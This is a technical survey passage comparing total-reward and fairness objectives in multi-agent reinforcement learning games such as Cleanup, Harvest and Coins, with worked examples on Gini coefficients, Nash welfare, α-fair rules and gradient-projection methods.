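For Cleanup, Gemp and colleagues added a constant to the fourth step, so the weights keep changing unless the return rises very quickly. The weights still change more after a bad trial than after a good one.

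Mixing redistributes reward without changing the total, because each agent's weights sum to 1. Suppose the three eaters earn 500 each, the two cleaners earn nothing, and every agent keeps 80% of its reward and assigns 5% to each of the others. Each cleaner's mixed reward is then 3 × 25 = 75, and each eater's is 400 + 2 × 25 = 450. The mixed rewards still add up to 1,500.

If every weight is one fifth, each agent learns from the group's average reward, which is the same as training on the total. D3C could therefore end up training on the total, but it starts with nearly selfish weights and changes them in response to how each agent's own learning is going.

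D3C has no term for fairness. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this limit with a two-player game in which the first player can raise the second's payoff by 1.1 points for every point it gives up. Total reward has no maximum, because larger sacrifices always increase it. At the selfish equilibrium both players get 0. D3C stopped at payoffs of about −1.08 and 1.16. The first player's loss was far smaller than an unlimited sacrifice, but it still did worse than at the selfish equilibrium, so the outcome was not a Pareto improvement.

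### Whether a high total required the sacrifice

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Woojun Kim and Katia Sycara made it easier for four agents to specialise by always starting two near the waste and two near the apples. When all four trained on the collective return, one of the agents near the apples learned to monopolise them, and one near the waste mainly cleaned.

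The Gini coefficient of the returns was 0.558. With four agents, its maximum is 0.75, and it would be 0.5 if two agents shared everything equally and the other two had nothing. Kim and Sycara's method, which prioritizes an agent's own return when that return is below the group's average, lowered the coefficient to 0.223. The average return was comparable, and the worst-off agent earned more than under any of the six other methods they tested.

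So the group did not need a monopoly to reach that average, even with starting places that encouraged one. The agents trained on total reward may not have reached the highest possible total, so that total could still require some agents to go without. The more equal outcome is also not a Pareto improvement, since the agent that had monopolised the apples was worse off.

Much of the reduction in inequality may come simply from giving some weight to each agent's own reward. One comparison method used fixed weights of 0.7 for the collective return and 0.3 for the agent's own return in each learning update. The resulting Gini coefficient was 0.266, close to that of the full method. Agents trained only on their own rewards had a coefficient of 0.522, but they learned little and so collected few apples.

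Inequality was milder in Kim and Sycara's version of Harvest, where two of the four agents start farther from the apples. Training on the collective return gave a Gini coefficient of 0.182, and their method reduced it to 0.093. Inequality was probably milder because agents in Harvest help the group by picking more slowly, which they can do while still eating. Agents that start farther away are at a disadvantage, but they don't have to spend their time on work that yields them no apples.

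Agents trained on total reward can also end up with too many of them cleaning. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents that shared all rewards equally. Typically, four agents cleaned and two picked apples, and the average reward was 230. When each agent's training reward was instead 20% its own reward and 80% the group average, two agents cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose by a third, to 306.

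Radke and colleagues suggest that the cleaners in the first group received so much shared reward that they had little incentive to learn to pick. Whatever the cause, the group trained on the total fell well short of the maximum total, so its cleaners' sacrifice cannot be defended on the grounds that it produced that maximum.

Mohamed and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how much total reward might be lost by making agents more equal. Their most productive five-agent groups harvested 1,530 apples per episode. Each agent received the same kind of bonus for the others' average reward as in the Harvest experiment, so the training was close to, but not identical to, training on total reward. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The poorest agent earned nothing throughout the run.

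In another group, each agent disliked unequal outcomes and used its own model of what was rewarding to judge the others' situation. All five took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Total reward was about 12% lower, but Nash welfare rose from 70 to 270. The study calculates Nash welfare as the geometric mean of the agents' returns after adding 1 to each, so that a single zero does not make the whole score zero.

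The 12% is the difference between two learned outcomes, and better training might raise either total, so sharing the work need not reduce total reward by that much. The returns are averages over many episodes, so the agents in the first group were not taking turns earning low returns.

### Whether the group could pay its cleaners

A reasonable defence of training on total reward is that a group could first produce as much as possible and then compensate the agents that cleaned. Welfare economists use a similar idea, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

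In the invented example, fixed roles produce 1,500 apples. If the eaters hand over enough to give everyone 300, all five agents do better than if they rotate roles within the episode, which gives them about 292 each. More generally, when reward can move between agents without loss, any outcome below the maximum total is Pareto-dominated by some division of the maximum.

The argument depends on little reward being lost in transfer. In the example, if more than about 6% of each transfer were lost, everyone would get more from rotation than from an equal split after compensation. Partly for this reason, *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the smallest transfer that makes cooperation worthwhile.

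It also depends on the payments actually taking place. Several methods let learning agents make them:

- With gifting, an agent can send reward to another as one of its actions. Gemp and colleagues describe a version in which the giver loses 1 point for each point it sends, so gifts leave the total unchanged.
- With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what the recipient does, such as cleaning.
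- With reward exchange, agents commit in advance to giving away a fixed fraction of everything they earn.

*Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) tests two agents on a tiny Cleanup map, one starting by the river and the other by the apples. When the agents can't give each other rewards, they earn very little. With LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), in which each agent learns what rewards to offer the other, they divide the work.

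An LIO agent chooses its gifts to raise its own return from the game, so it has a reason to offer enough to keep the other agent cleaning, but no reason to offer an equal share. The gifts do not come out of the giver's reward, although a penalty discourages large ones. Gemp and colleagues object that such methods leave the source of the extra reward unexplained. The gifts raise the cleaner's recorded reward, but the eater gives up no apples.

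Reward exchange avoids the problem of created reward. In Willis and colleagues' version, agent i keeps a fraction s of its own return and receives an equal share of what the others give away:

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

With seven agents, setting s to 1/7 gives everyone the group average, which is equivalent to training on the total. Willis and colleagues started with selfish agents and lowered s to find the largest value at which the agents did as well as the best group. In Cleanup, this value was between 0.25 and 0.29, so the agents could keep up to about a quarter of their own rewards and still cooperate fully. In Harvest, it was between 0.29 and 0.33.

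Before the exchange, three agents in a recorded run cleaned at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared and returned to cleaning only after apples had stopped growing. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full time. It picked no apples but received a share of every apple the others picked.

That share can be substantial. At s = 0.25, each agent gives 12.5% of its return to each of the other six. The groups averaged 4,613 apples, so an agent that only cleaned and picked none would receive about 577. If the other six picked equal amounts, each would end up with about 673. The cleaner would therefore get 86% as much as an eater, whereas without sharing it would get nothing.

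Whether this counts as compensation depends on what happens to the reward. In most such experiments, the exchanged reward is a number that the learning algorithm uses to update an agent's policy. Once training ends, the cleaner keeps cleaning and the eaters keep eating without giving it any apples. Kim and Sycara similarly object that gifts are not part of the reward the task provides, and they measure fairness by apples alone. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, agents also give away part of their own rewards, but the fairness scores include these gifts.

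The same behaviour can score as equal or unequal depending on whether equality is calculated before or after rewards are shared. Radke and colleagues calculate it after sharing, so their six agents that share everything have a perfect score of 1 by definition. If only the apples each agent picked were counted, four cleaners with none and two pickers with equal harvests would score 0.33.

Whether we count shared reward or apples collected can also change which outcomes are Pareto improvements. When the agents became slightly self-interested, the average reward rose from 230 to 306. Even an agent that picked nothing gained in shared reward, because it received 80% of 306, or about 244. But the two original pickers had collected over 700 apples each, and with four agents picking, each picker collected fewer. If the original two were still picking, they ended up with fewer apples, so the change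 was not a Pareto improvement by that measure.

Kim and Sycara's objection is strongest when the reward stands for something that agents cannot transfer, such as a shorter wait at a junction. If the reward stands for money, agents can make real payments that match the training scheme. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their profits, which would be real compensation as long as the payments continued.

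Promising to share rewards equally affects what the group learns, because it weakens the link between an agent's actions and its reward. Hughes and colleagues note that this problem gets worse in larger groups. The argument that sharing can compensate the cleaners assumes that the group has already reached the maximum total reward, but in Radke and colleagues' experiment equal sharing itself kept the total down. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* instead builds the division of reward into the objective, using proportional fairness.

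### Measuring equality of labour

Equality of reward does not measure how the work was divided. If two agents each ate 50 apples but only one ever cleaned, the equality metric would be 1, the same as if they had shared the cleaning.

Wei and colleagues propose a second measure, which they call the mutual metric. For N agents, where Lᵢ is the number of steps on which agent i uses the cleaning action, it is:

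M = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Lᵢ − Lⱼ| / (2(N − 1) Σᵢ Lᵢ)

This is their corrected equality metric, calculated from labour instead of reward. It is 1 when all agents clean equally often and 0 when one agent does all the cleaning. Two equal cleaners in a group of five would score 0.25. In Mohamed and colleagues' most productive group, where two agents did 96% of the cleaning, the score could be at most 0.3.

Wei and colleagues used the measure on two-agent Cleanup, in a harder version where the cleaning beam fails half the time. When agents were trained on total reward, one cleaned and the other free-rode in all ten runs, and M was 0.0. With Wei and colleagues' method, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs, and M was 0.74. The pairs trained on total reward did almost the same amount of cleaning as the others but collected 42% less reward.

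Here, the total was higher when both agents cleaned, so the group gained nothing from one agent giving up reward to do all the cleaning. However, such an unreliable beam may favour having two cleaners. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the authors' method and in none with training on the total. Agents trained only on their own rewards also split into a cleaner and a free rider in every run of both versions, so an unequal division of labour can arise without training on the total.

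A low M can reflect either useful specialisation or free-riding. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) distinguishes them in groups of five language-model agents by tracking both the effective number of cleaners and the total waste cleared. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level, and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests specialisation. The results suggest free-riding in groups of GPT-6-Sol, which cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less.

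Labour equality also needs a separate justification from reward equality. Cleaning in this game carries no negative reward. An agent that cleans loses only time it could have spent eating, and its return already reflects that loss. If a designer thinks cleaning is a burden in itself, the reward function is missing a penalty, and adding it would change the total as well as the measures of equality. M counts how often an agent fires the cleaning beam, so an agent that fires and misses gets as much credit as one that clears waste. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by counting the waste each agent removes.

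## Replacing total reward with a fairness objective in Cleanup

Training on total reward gives agents no incentive to leave apples for those who clean. To address this, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, by Yao-hua Franck Xu and colleagues, replaces the sum of the agents' returns with the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which is Nash welfare. Agents trained on this objective shared the apples almost equally and, more surprisingly, collected about three times as many as agents trained on total reward.

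### What the logarithm changes

Let Vⱼ be the return that agent j can expect from the start of an episode, given everyone's current policies. Training on total reward maximises the sum of these values. Xu and colleagues instead have each agent i maximise

log Vᵢ + c × Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Vⱼ

averaged over the possible starting positions. The constant c, which they call the altruism level, sets how much agent i cares about the others. At c = 1 all the agents share one objective, the plain sum of logarithms. This is the fully cooperative setting.

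Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it works out better than expected. For agent j, the advantage Aⱼ measures this: it is what j can expect after the group's joint action minus what it could expect before. The new learning rule follows in three steps:

1. When the objective is the total, agent i adjusts the probability of its action in proportion to Σⱼ Aⱼ, the advantages of all the agents added up.
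2. By the chain rule, the gradient of log Vⱼ is the gradient of Vⱼ divided by Vⱼ.
3. With the sum of logarithms as the objective, agent i therefore uses Σⱼ Aⱼ/Vⱼ in place of Σⱼ Aⱼ. If c is below 1, it also multiplies every term but its own by c.

An agent expecting a return of 1 thus counts ten times as much as one expecting 10. If an action would give the richer agent 2 more points and the poorer one 0.5 fewer, the plain sum of the changes is +1.5, so training on the total encourages the action. The weighted sum is 2/10 − 0.5/1 = −0.3, so training on the logarithms discourages it.

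Dividing by Vⱼ turns each gain or loss into a percentage, hence the name proportional fairness. If the agents can randomise between outcomes, an outcome is best under this rule when no feasible change would make the percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero.

The weight 1/Vⱼ grows without limit as Vⱼ approaches zero, and agents that have not yet learned to eat in Cleanup have values near zero. A follow-up by the same researchers, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, adds 0.1 to every value, so an agent with a value of zero has a weight of 10, and an agent with a value of 10 has a weight of about 0.1.

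### Seven eaters against two

Xu and colleagues used the version of Cleanup in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of social dilemmas built to run quickly on graphics processors. Seven agents, each with its own neural networks, started at random positions and trained for 300,000 steps. An agent that starts near the apples has an early advantage over one that starts near the river, and the researchers kept episodes short, at 100 steps, to see how this affected learning.

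The main experiment compared the two objectives at c = 1, using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, to train a group of agents on each. By the end of training, the group trained on the logarithms ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. The group trained on the total levelled off near 40. Only two of its agents learned to harvest, while the other five cleaned or did nothing.

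The Gini coefficient of the second group was close to 0.8. With seven agents, the maximum is 6/7, or about 0.86, and it would be 5/7, or about 0.71, if two agents split all the apples equally. With two agents eating, a value of 0.8 means one of them took roughly four fifths of the apples in a typical episode.

Tripling the total was probably still not a Pareto improvement. If two agents ate 40 apples between them, at least one averaged 20 or more, while seven agents sharing 120 apples average about 17. The five agents that had eaten none gained a lot, but the one that had eaten the most probably lost a little.

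### Why total reward lost on its own measure

A group that exactly maximised total reward would collect at least as many apples as a group trained on any other objective. Both objectives discount later rewards, which could slightly affect the raw count of apples, but hardly by a factor of three within 100 steps. The group trained on total reward must therefore have stopped at least 80 apples short of the maximum. The experiment shows that these agents learned more easily from the logarithms, but it cannot show that total reward is the wrong target for someone who only wants apples.

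Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to which rewards. An agent trained on the total receives reward whenever any of the seven agents eats, whatever it does itself. Its own actions have little visible effect on that signal, and it can settle into a role that earns no reward of its own. They argue that dividing by Vⱼ greatly reduces the weight of the other agents' rewards.

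That is right for agents that are doing badly. If one agent has an expected reward of 1 and the other six have 10 each, the poor agent's own advantage gets 1/(1 + 6 × 0.1), or 63%, of the weight in its update, compared with one seventh, or 14%, under total reward. A poor agent that happens to pick an apple therefore gets a much clearer signal that picking is worthwhile.

For the six richer agents the effect is the reverse, since each one's own share of the weight falls from 14% to 6%. Once all seven expect the same return, the weights are equal again and the update points in the same direction as under total reward. The logarithm makes credit assignment easier for whoever is behind, which may be enough to stop a group from settling on two eaters, but it does not solve credit assignment in general.

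The experiments with different altruism levels fit this account. Among the groups trained on logarithms with the PPO-based method, the fully cooperative one (c = 1) did worst on both total apples and equality, which the researchers had not expected. The best level was c = 0.7. At c = 0.2, the harvest fell because agents had too little incentive to coordinate the cleaning. The Gini coefficients were all between about 0.05 and 0.2. When returns are equal, an agent's own reward has 19% of the weight at c = 0.7, compared with 14% at c = 1. A second, less stable algorithm did best at c = 0.5, but its noisy training curves make the comparison hard to trust.

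Xu and colleagues' experiments also lack a control, because they trained on the plain total only at c = 1, where even their own objective did worst. Radke and colleagues had already raised a Cleanup group's average reward by a third with ordinary rewards by making each agent slightly self-interested. Each agent gave every other agent's reward 0.4 times the weight of its own. Training a group on plain rewards with c between 0.4 and 0.7 would show how much of the threefold gain came from the logarithm and how much slight self-interest could have achieved.

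The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect logarithms to help when c is below 1. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with positive payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if c is at least log(T/R)/log(R/S), where R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T is the reward for exploiting a cooperator, and S is the reward for being exploited. With T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, this threshold is 0.26. With plain rewards, it is (T − R)/(R − S), or 0.5. Logarithms always lower the threshold because they shrink the gain from 3 to 4 more than the loss from 3 to 1. But at c = 1, cooperation is an equilibrium under both objectives, so this argument does not explain the result of 120 apples against 40.

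The environment also favoured equality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents are too few to make apples truly scarce. An idle agent that starts eating therefore takes little from the others, and raises both total reward and equality. They suggest testing more agents with slower regrowth, where one agent's eating would more often leave less for the others.

The agents may also not have finished learning. Guo and colleagues note that groups train more slowly when each agent has its own network than when all agents share one. The published curves average over a rolling window of 50 runs, with bands marking the highest and lowest values in the window, so they do not show how much independently trained groups would differ.

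Xu and colleagues had named HAPPO and HATRPO as stronger algorithms for a fairer test of total reward, and they ran that test in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*. In both algorithms, agents update one after another in random order, and each takes account of the changes that the earlier ones have just made. Episodes lasted 500 steps. In Cleanup, the fair objective's advantage in total apples was now "minimal", and all the methods ended up cleaning about 200 times per episode. In Harvest, the fair versions collected slightly more apples than the versions trained on total reward and had lower Gini coefficients.

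The threefold gap largely disappeared once agents trained on total reward used a better learning algorithm and longer episodes. Both changed at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The fairness objective kept much more of its advantage in equality than in apples.

The follow-up also proves that, in an idealised version of the method, the objective never falls from one round of updates to the next, and learning can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. Because all the agents share the objective, this means that no agent can raise it by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium may not maximise the objective. Suppose the river is so dirty that two agents must clean at once before anything grows. If everyone waits in the field, a single agent that starts cleaning achieves nothing, so waiting is an equilibrium under both total reward and Nash welfare, even though it is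 Pareto-dominated.

### Two families of fairness objective

Nash welfare is the member of the α-fair family with α = 1. For other values of α, the learning rule divides each advantage by Vⱼ^α instead of Vⱼ. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) interprets α as an exchange rate. If a poorer agent with return x gains one small unit, an agent with a higher return y can lose (y/x)^α units before the score falls. For an agent with 10 and another with 1, the rates are:

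| α | Rule | Units the richer agent may lose per unit the poorer one gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Total reward | 1 |
| 0.5 | Halfway to Nash welfare | 3.2 |
| 1 | Nash welfare | 10 |
| 2 | Stronger priority for the poor | 100 |
| No limit | Maximin | Any amount |

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* tested α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values generally gave more equal outcomes, but training became unstable above 1. At these values, the terms for successful agents almost vanish from the update, so the whole group follows the signal from its worst learner. If that agent is stuck or exploring badly, every agent's updates become erratic.

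The generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the poorest agent always has the largest weight. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the outcome (12, 12, 0) scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 12 = 6, and (7, 7, 7) scores 7. Equal weights give total reward, up to a constant factor, and putting all the weight on the poorest agent gives maximin. Total reward multiplied by the equality metric, which Caftory and colleagues used as a training target in Harvest, also belongs to this family.

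The generalised Gini function weights each agent only by its rank, so an agent that is behind by one apple gets the same extra weight as one that is behind by a hundred. In the α-fair family, the weight grows with the gap. But the generalised Gini function works with zero and negative returns, unlike Nash welfare.

Both families satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle when α is above zero or the weights strictly decrease. Under this principle, moving reward from a richer agent to a poorer one, without reversing their order, improves the outcome. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, list it with two other requirements: relabelling the agents should not change the score, and the score should rise when some agents gain and none lose.

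That last requirement is what guarantees Pareto efficiency. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes how raising α from zero moves the best outcome along the Pareto frontier, from the highest total towards maximin. For exact maximisers, the guarantees are:

- Every finite α gives an efficient outcome when returns are positive. With α at 1 or above, this fails if every feasible outcome leaves someone with nothing, because then all of them tie for the worst possible score. Adding a small constant to each return restores the guarantee.
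- The generalised Gini function gives an efficient outcome if every weight is strictly positive, including the weight on the richest agent.
- Maximin guarantees only that no other outcome is better for everyone. Ties need a further rule, such as comparing the second-poorest agents.

Adding a separate equality score to the total gives no such guarantee. Kumar and Yeoh also allow this form, with variance as one possible measure of inequality. If the objective is the total minus the variance, going from (5, 5) to (5, 15) raises the total by 10 but the variance by 25, so the objective falls by 15. A group maximizing it would reject this change, even though one agent gains ten apples and the other loses none.

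The guarantee also does not cover Xu and colleagues' best-performing groups, those with c below 1. The agents in each of these groups had different objectives, so the group had no single function to maximise.

### The price of fairness

Even with perfect learning, a fair objective may reduce total reward. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) credits a 2011 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues with naming this loss the price of fairness. It is defined as the highest possible total minus the total at the fair optimum, divided by the highest possible total, so it can't be negative. Using the learned totals from the Cleanup experiment gives (40 − 120)/40 = −2, another sign that 40 was far below the maximum.

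How high the price can go depends on the number of agents and how their interests conflict. An invented example extends the earlier case of three agents choosing between two options. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 to every agent in a first group at once, while each agent in a second group earns 1 only from an option of its own. The agents divide their time among the options:

| First group + second group | Highest total | Total under Nash welfare (price) | Total under maximin (price) |
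|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 1 | 2 | 1.67 (17%) | 1.5 (25%) |
| 5 + 5 | 5 | 3 (40%) | 1.67 (67%) |
| 50 + 50 | 50 | 25.5 (49%) | 1.96 (96%) |

Maximin gives every option equal time, so with 51 options, the one that serves fifty agents at once runs only 2% of the time. Nash welfare runs it half the time. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) reports the same pattern more generally: the worst-case loss under maximin can approach the whole total as the number of agents grows. This bound does not predict the loss in a particular game. The paper also describes an earlier maximin allocation whose total comes close to the maximum in large problems, under restrictive assumptions.

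Nobody knows how much total reward a fairness objective gives up in Cleanup, because nobody knows the highest possible total. The walking time between river and field suggests that fixed roles should have some advantage, but the near-tie in the follow-up suggests that this advantage is small compared with the shortfalls caused by imperfect learning.

### Fairness in each episode or on average

Total reward is the same whether one averages over episodes before or after adding up the agents' returns, but the order can matter for any fairness objective that favours equal returns.

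If two agents alternate between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), their average returns are (5, 5), with a product of 25. But the product in every episode is 0, so the average product is also 0. A policy that gives (4, 4) in every episode scores 16 on both measures. Alternating is therefore better under the welfare of expected returns (the product of the averages), while the steady policy is better under expected welfare (the average of the products).

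The choice also affects Pareto efficiency. Alternating gives each agent an average return of 5, and the steady policy gives each agent 4, so alternating dominates in average returns. The steady policy still has higher expected welfare. The efficiency guarantees listed above apply to expected returns only if the objective applies the welfare function to expected returns.

The appropriate version depends on what an episode represents. If the same agents meet many times and can wait their turn, alternating is better for both. If an episode represents a whole lifetime or a famine, a good average across episodes doesn't help an agent that gets nothing in one of them, so the argument for guaranteeing each agent something in every episode is much stronger.

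Xu and colleagues' objective in Cleanup lies between the two. It takes the logarithm of each agent's expected return from a given starting position, then averages over starting positions. This lets chance events during an episode even out, but not luck in the starting position. Suppose the returns from two equally likely starting positions are (10, 1) and (1, 10). Each agent averages 5.5, but returns of (4, 4) from both positions would score higher, because 4 × 4 is more than 10 × 1. The objective therefore discourages letting whoever starts near the apples eat while the others clean, even if everyone gets an equal share in the long run.

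Researchers sometimes state one of these objectives, expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns, and optimise the other. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness and sets out to maximise the welfare of expected returns. However, its method rewards each step by how much it raises the welfare of the returns accumulated so far. Over an episode these increases add up to the welfare of the final returns, so their average over episodes is expected welfare. The paper measures welfare with a generalised Gini function, which gives the same score for both objectives if the agents' returns rank in the same order in every episode, but not if the agents take turns being ahead. For example, if two agents take turns receiving 10 and 0, with a weight of 0.8 on the lower return and 0.2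 on the higher, expected welfare is 2 and the welfare of expected returns is 5.

The distinction also determines whether agents need memory. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which the returns so far are (10, 0) and the remaining choice is between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5). Adding (0, 10) is better because it brings the total to (10, 10), although (5, 5) looks fairer if past returns are ignored.

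Suppose instead that chance first gives either (10, 0) or (0, 10), with equal probability, and that (10, 0) is also available as a second choice. To be fair within every episode, an agent must remember the first outcome and compensate whoever lost, which gives (10, 10) every time. Without memory, it can still be fair on average by always adding (5, 5), which also gives 10 each on average, although every episode ends 15 to 5.

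### What happened when other systems optimised fairness

In the same paper, Siddique and colleagues trained three versions of Q-learning on the generalised Gini function. The first used only the current state, the second also tracked rewards so far, and the third could also randomise its actions. In each version, a single decision-maker served several interests, such as the populations of sea otters and of the abalone they eat, or seven products competing for advertising space. All three scored higher on welfare than methods that learn a range of weighted sums. In a resource-gathering game, the randomising version produced less equal results than the other two, but it collected more in total and still had the highest welfare score.

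The inference-time method leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities with a separately trained estimate of welfare. Siddique and colleagues tested it on a task in which one agent gathers four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table gives the total reward, with the reward from the least-collected crop in brackets:

| Base algorithm | Trained on the total | Trained on generalised Gini | Trained on the total, then adjusted |
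|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 (0.01) | 483 (52) | 804 (0.03) |
| A2C | 600 (0.01) | 614 (0.00) | 695 (0.02) |
| DQN | 530 (0.09) | 619 (0.05) | 639 (0.22) |

The adjustment for fairness raised the average total with all three algorithms, so, as in Cleanup, the policies trained on the total had not maximised it. But the adjustment hardly helped the least-collected crop, probably because it can only reweight the actions of a policy that had learned to gather almost only one crop.

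The neglected crop gained substantially only when PPO was trained on the generalised Gini function from the start, and total reward in that case was 40% below the highest in the table. Agents trained with A2C on the same function collected none of the least-collected crop. Training on either fairness or total reward therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on that measure.

Kumar and Yeoh also avoid retraining. A central arbitrator assigns resources using each agent's estimate of an allocation's long-run value to it, plus a bonus for the resulting gain in fairness. If Nash welfare is the measure, giving an allocation worth 2 to an agent that already has 10 increases fairness by log(12/10) = 0.18, while giving it to an agent with 1 increases fairness by log(3/1) = 1.10. A second term discourages well-off agents from taking resources that a poorer agent could use. Without it, an agent would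 get no credit for holding back. In simulations of ridesharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation, the method consistently did better than strong alternatives.

A fairness objective can also apply to the rules of a game while the players remain selfish. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Akshay Dodwadmath and Setareh Maghsudi train a mediator that only chooses which agent moves first, as the leader. It tries to maximise the lowest expected return and tracks what each agent has earned. Where moving first is an advantage, selfish agents learn to act fairly because doing so gets them chosen again. The mediator's choice shows whose turn it is, which agents who take turns cleaning otherwise have no way to know. But every agent has to accept that choice, and the method assumes that the others respond to the leader by maximising their immediate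 reward. Cleaning a river has no immediate reward, so the mediator could not be added to Cleanup without changes.

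## What equality costs in a coin game with unequal opportunities

The total reward lost by making returns equal is unknown in Cleanup, but it can be calculated by hand in Coins, a simpler game for two agents. In the unequal version that Kim and Sycara built for *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, equal returns reduce the total by at least 44% from its maximum.

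### The rules of Coins

The coin game comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017). A red agent and a green agent move around a small grid on which red and green coins appear. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If the other agent would otherwise have collected that coin, it ends up 3 worse off, because it also misses the reward of 1.

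In the original game, the two coin colours are equally common. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents on the sum of both returns and others, the selfish agents, on their own return. In test games, two agents trained on the sum averaged 68 each, while two selfish agents averaged 2 each. Their figures imply that a selfish agent paired with one trained on the sum earned about 109, while its partner earned about −56. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total return.

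Selfish agents get a lower total reward because they take more of each other's coins, though they collect about as many coins overall. In the version by Guo and colleagues, pairs trained on total reward collected about 164 coins per episode, almost all of their own colour, for a total reward of 164. Self-interested pairs collected about 101 coins of their own colour, but their total reward was only 39. Each coin of the other agent's colour lowers the total by 1, so they must have taken about 62 of those, which makes about 163 coins in all. *JaxMARL* (2023) points out that agents that ignore colour have an expected return of 0.

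When the colours are equally common, the outcome with the highest total reward also gives both agents the same return, so maximising total reward does not conflict with equality.

### The frontier when 15 coins in 16 are green

Kim and Sycara made 15 of every 16 coins green, on average, and kept the rewards the same. The total is still highest when each agent collects only its own colour, but the green agent has 15 times as many coins to collect as the other agent.

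To work out the Pareto frontier, assume that the agents collect every coin and that either agent can reach any of them. If the red agent takes q of the green coins in an average batch of 16, the green agent's return is 15 − 3q and the red agent's is 1 + q, for a total of 16 − 2q.

| Outcome | Green coins taken by red | Green's return | Red's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
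| Highest Nash welfare | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Equal returns | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Red takes everything | 15 | −30 | 16 | −14 |

Maximizing total reward gives the green agent 0.94 per coin and the red agent 0.06, for a total of 1. Maximizing Nash welfare gives them 0.56 and 0.19, for a total of 0.75. Equalizing rewards gives each agent 0.28, for a total of 0.56.

All four outcomes are Pareto-efficient. Even the last one is, because red already has the highest return it can get, and any coin green took back would lower it. An outcome is inefficient only if coins go uncollected or each agent takes some of the other's colour. In the second case, if each agent left one more coin to its owner, each would gain 3 and lose 1, for a net gain of 2.

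Under Nash welfare, red takes two coins beyond its own, because this objective compares percentage changes in return. The first coin doubles red's return and lowers green's by only 20%. After the second, green's return is 9 and red's is 3, so another coin would raise red's return by a third and lower green's by a third, with no further gain. Under maximin, red takes coins until the returns are equal, since green would be the worse-off agent beyond that point. In the α-fair family, rules with α below about 0.41 leave red with only its own coin.

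Changing the weights in a weighted sum does not lead to a compromise, because each green coin that red takes lowers green's reward by 3 and raises red's by 1 everywhere on this part of the frontier. When red's weight is between a third of green's and three times green's, the weighted sum is highest at (15, 1). Above three times, it is highest when red takes everything. At exactly three times, all the outcomes in the table tie.

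### How the algorithm handles conflicting gradients

Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, has each agent estimate two returns, its own and the group's average. For each of them, the agent calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to change its policy's parameters to raise that return fastest. The gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, meaning that a small step along one would lower the other return. Each update then works as follows:

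1. The agent calculates both gradients and checks whether they conflict.
2. If they don't, it follows a weighted average of the two. In Coins, the weights are equal.
3. If they do, it compares its own return with the group's average and takes the gradient of whichever is lower. It then removes the part that would reduce the other return: g = g_low − (g_low · g_high / ‖g_high‖²) g_high.
4. It takes a small step in the resulting direction.

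For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the gradient of the agent's own return is (2, 1), and the gradient of the average return is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. If the agent's own return is lower than the average, the agent's step is (2, 1) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5). This step is perpendicular to the gradient of the average, so a very small step in this direction raises the agent's own return and leaves the average almost unchanged.

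The projection in the third step comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced it for training one network on several tasks. That method projects both gradients and combines them. FCGrad projects only one, so during a conflict an agent that is behind tries to increase its own return, and an agent that is ahead tries to increase the group's.

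### What the two theorems guarantee

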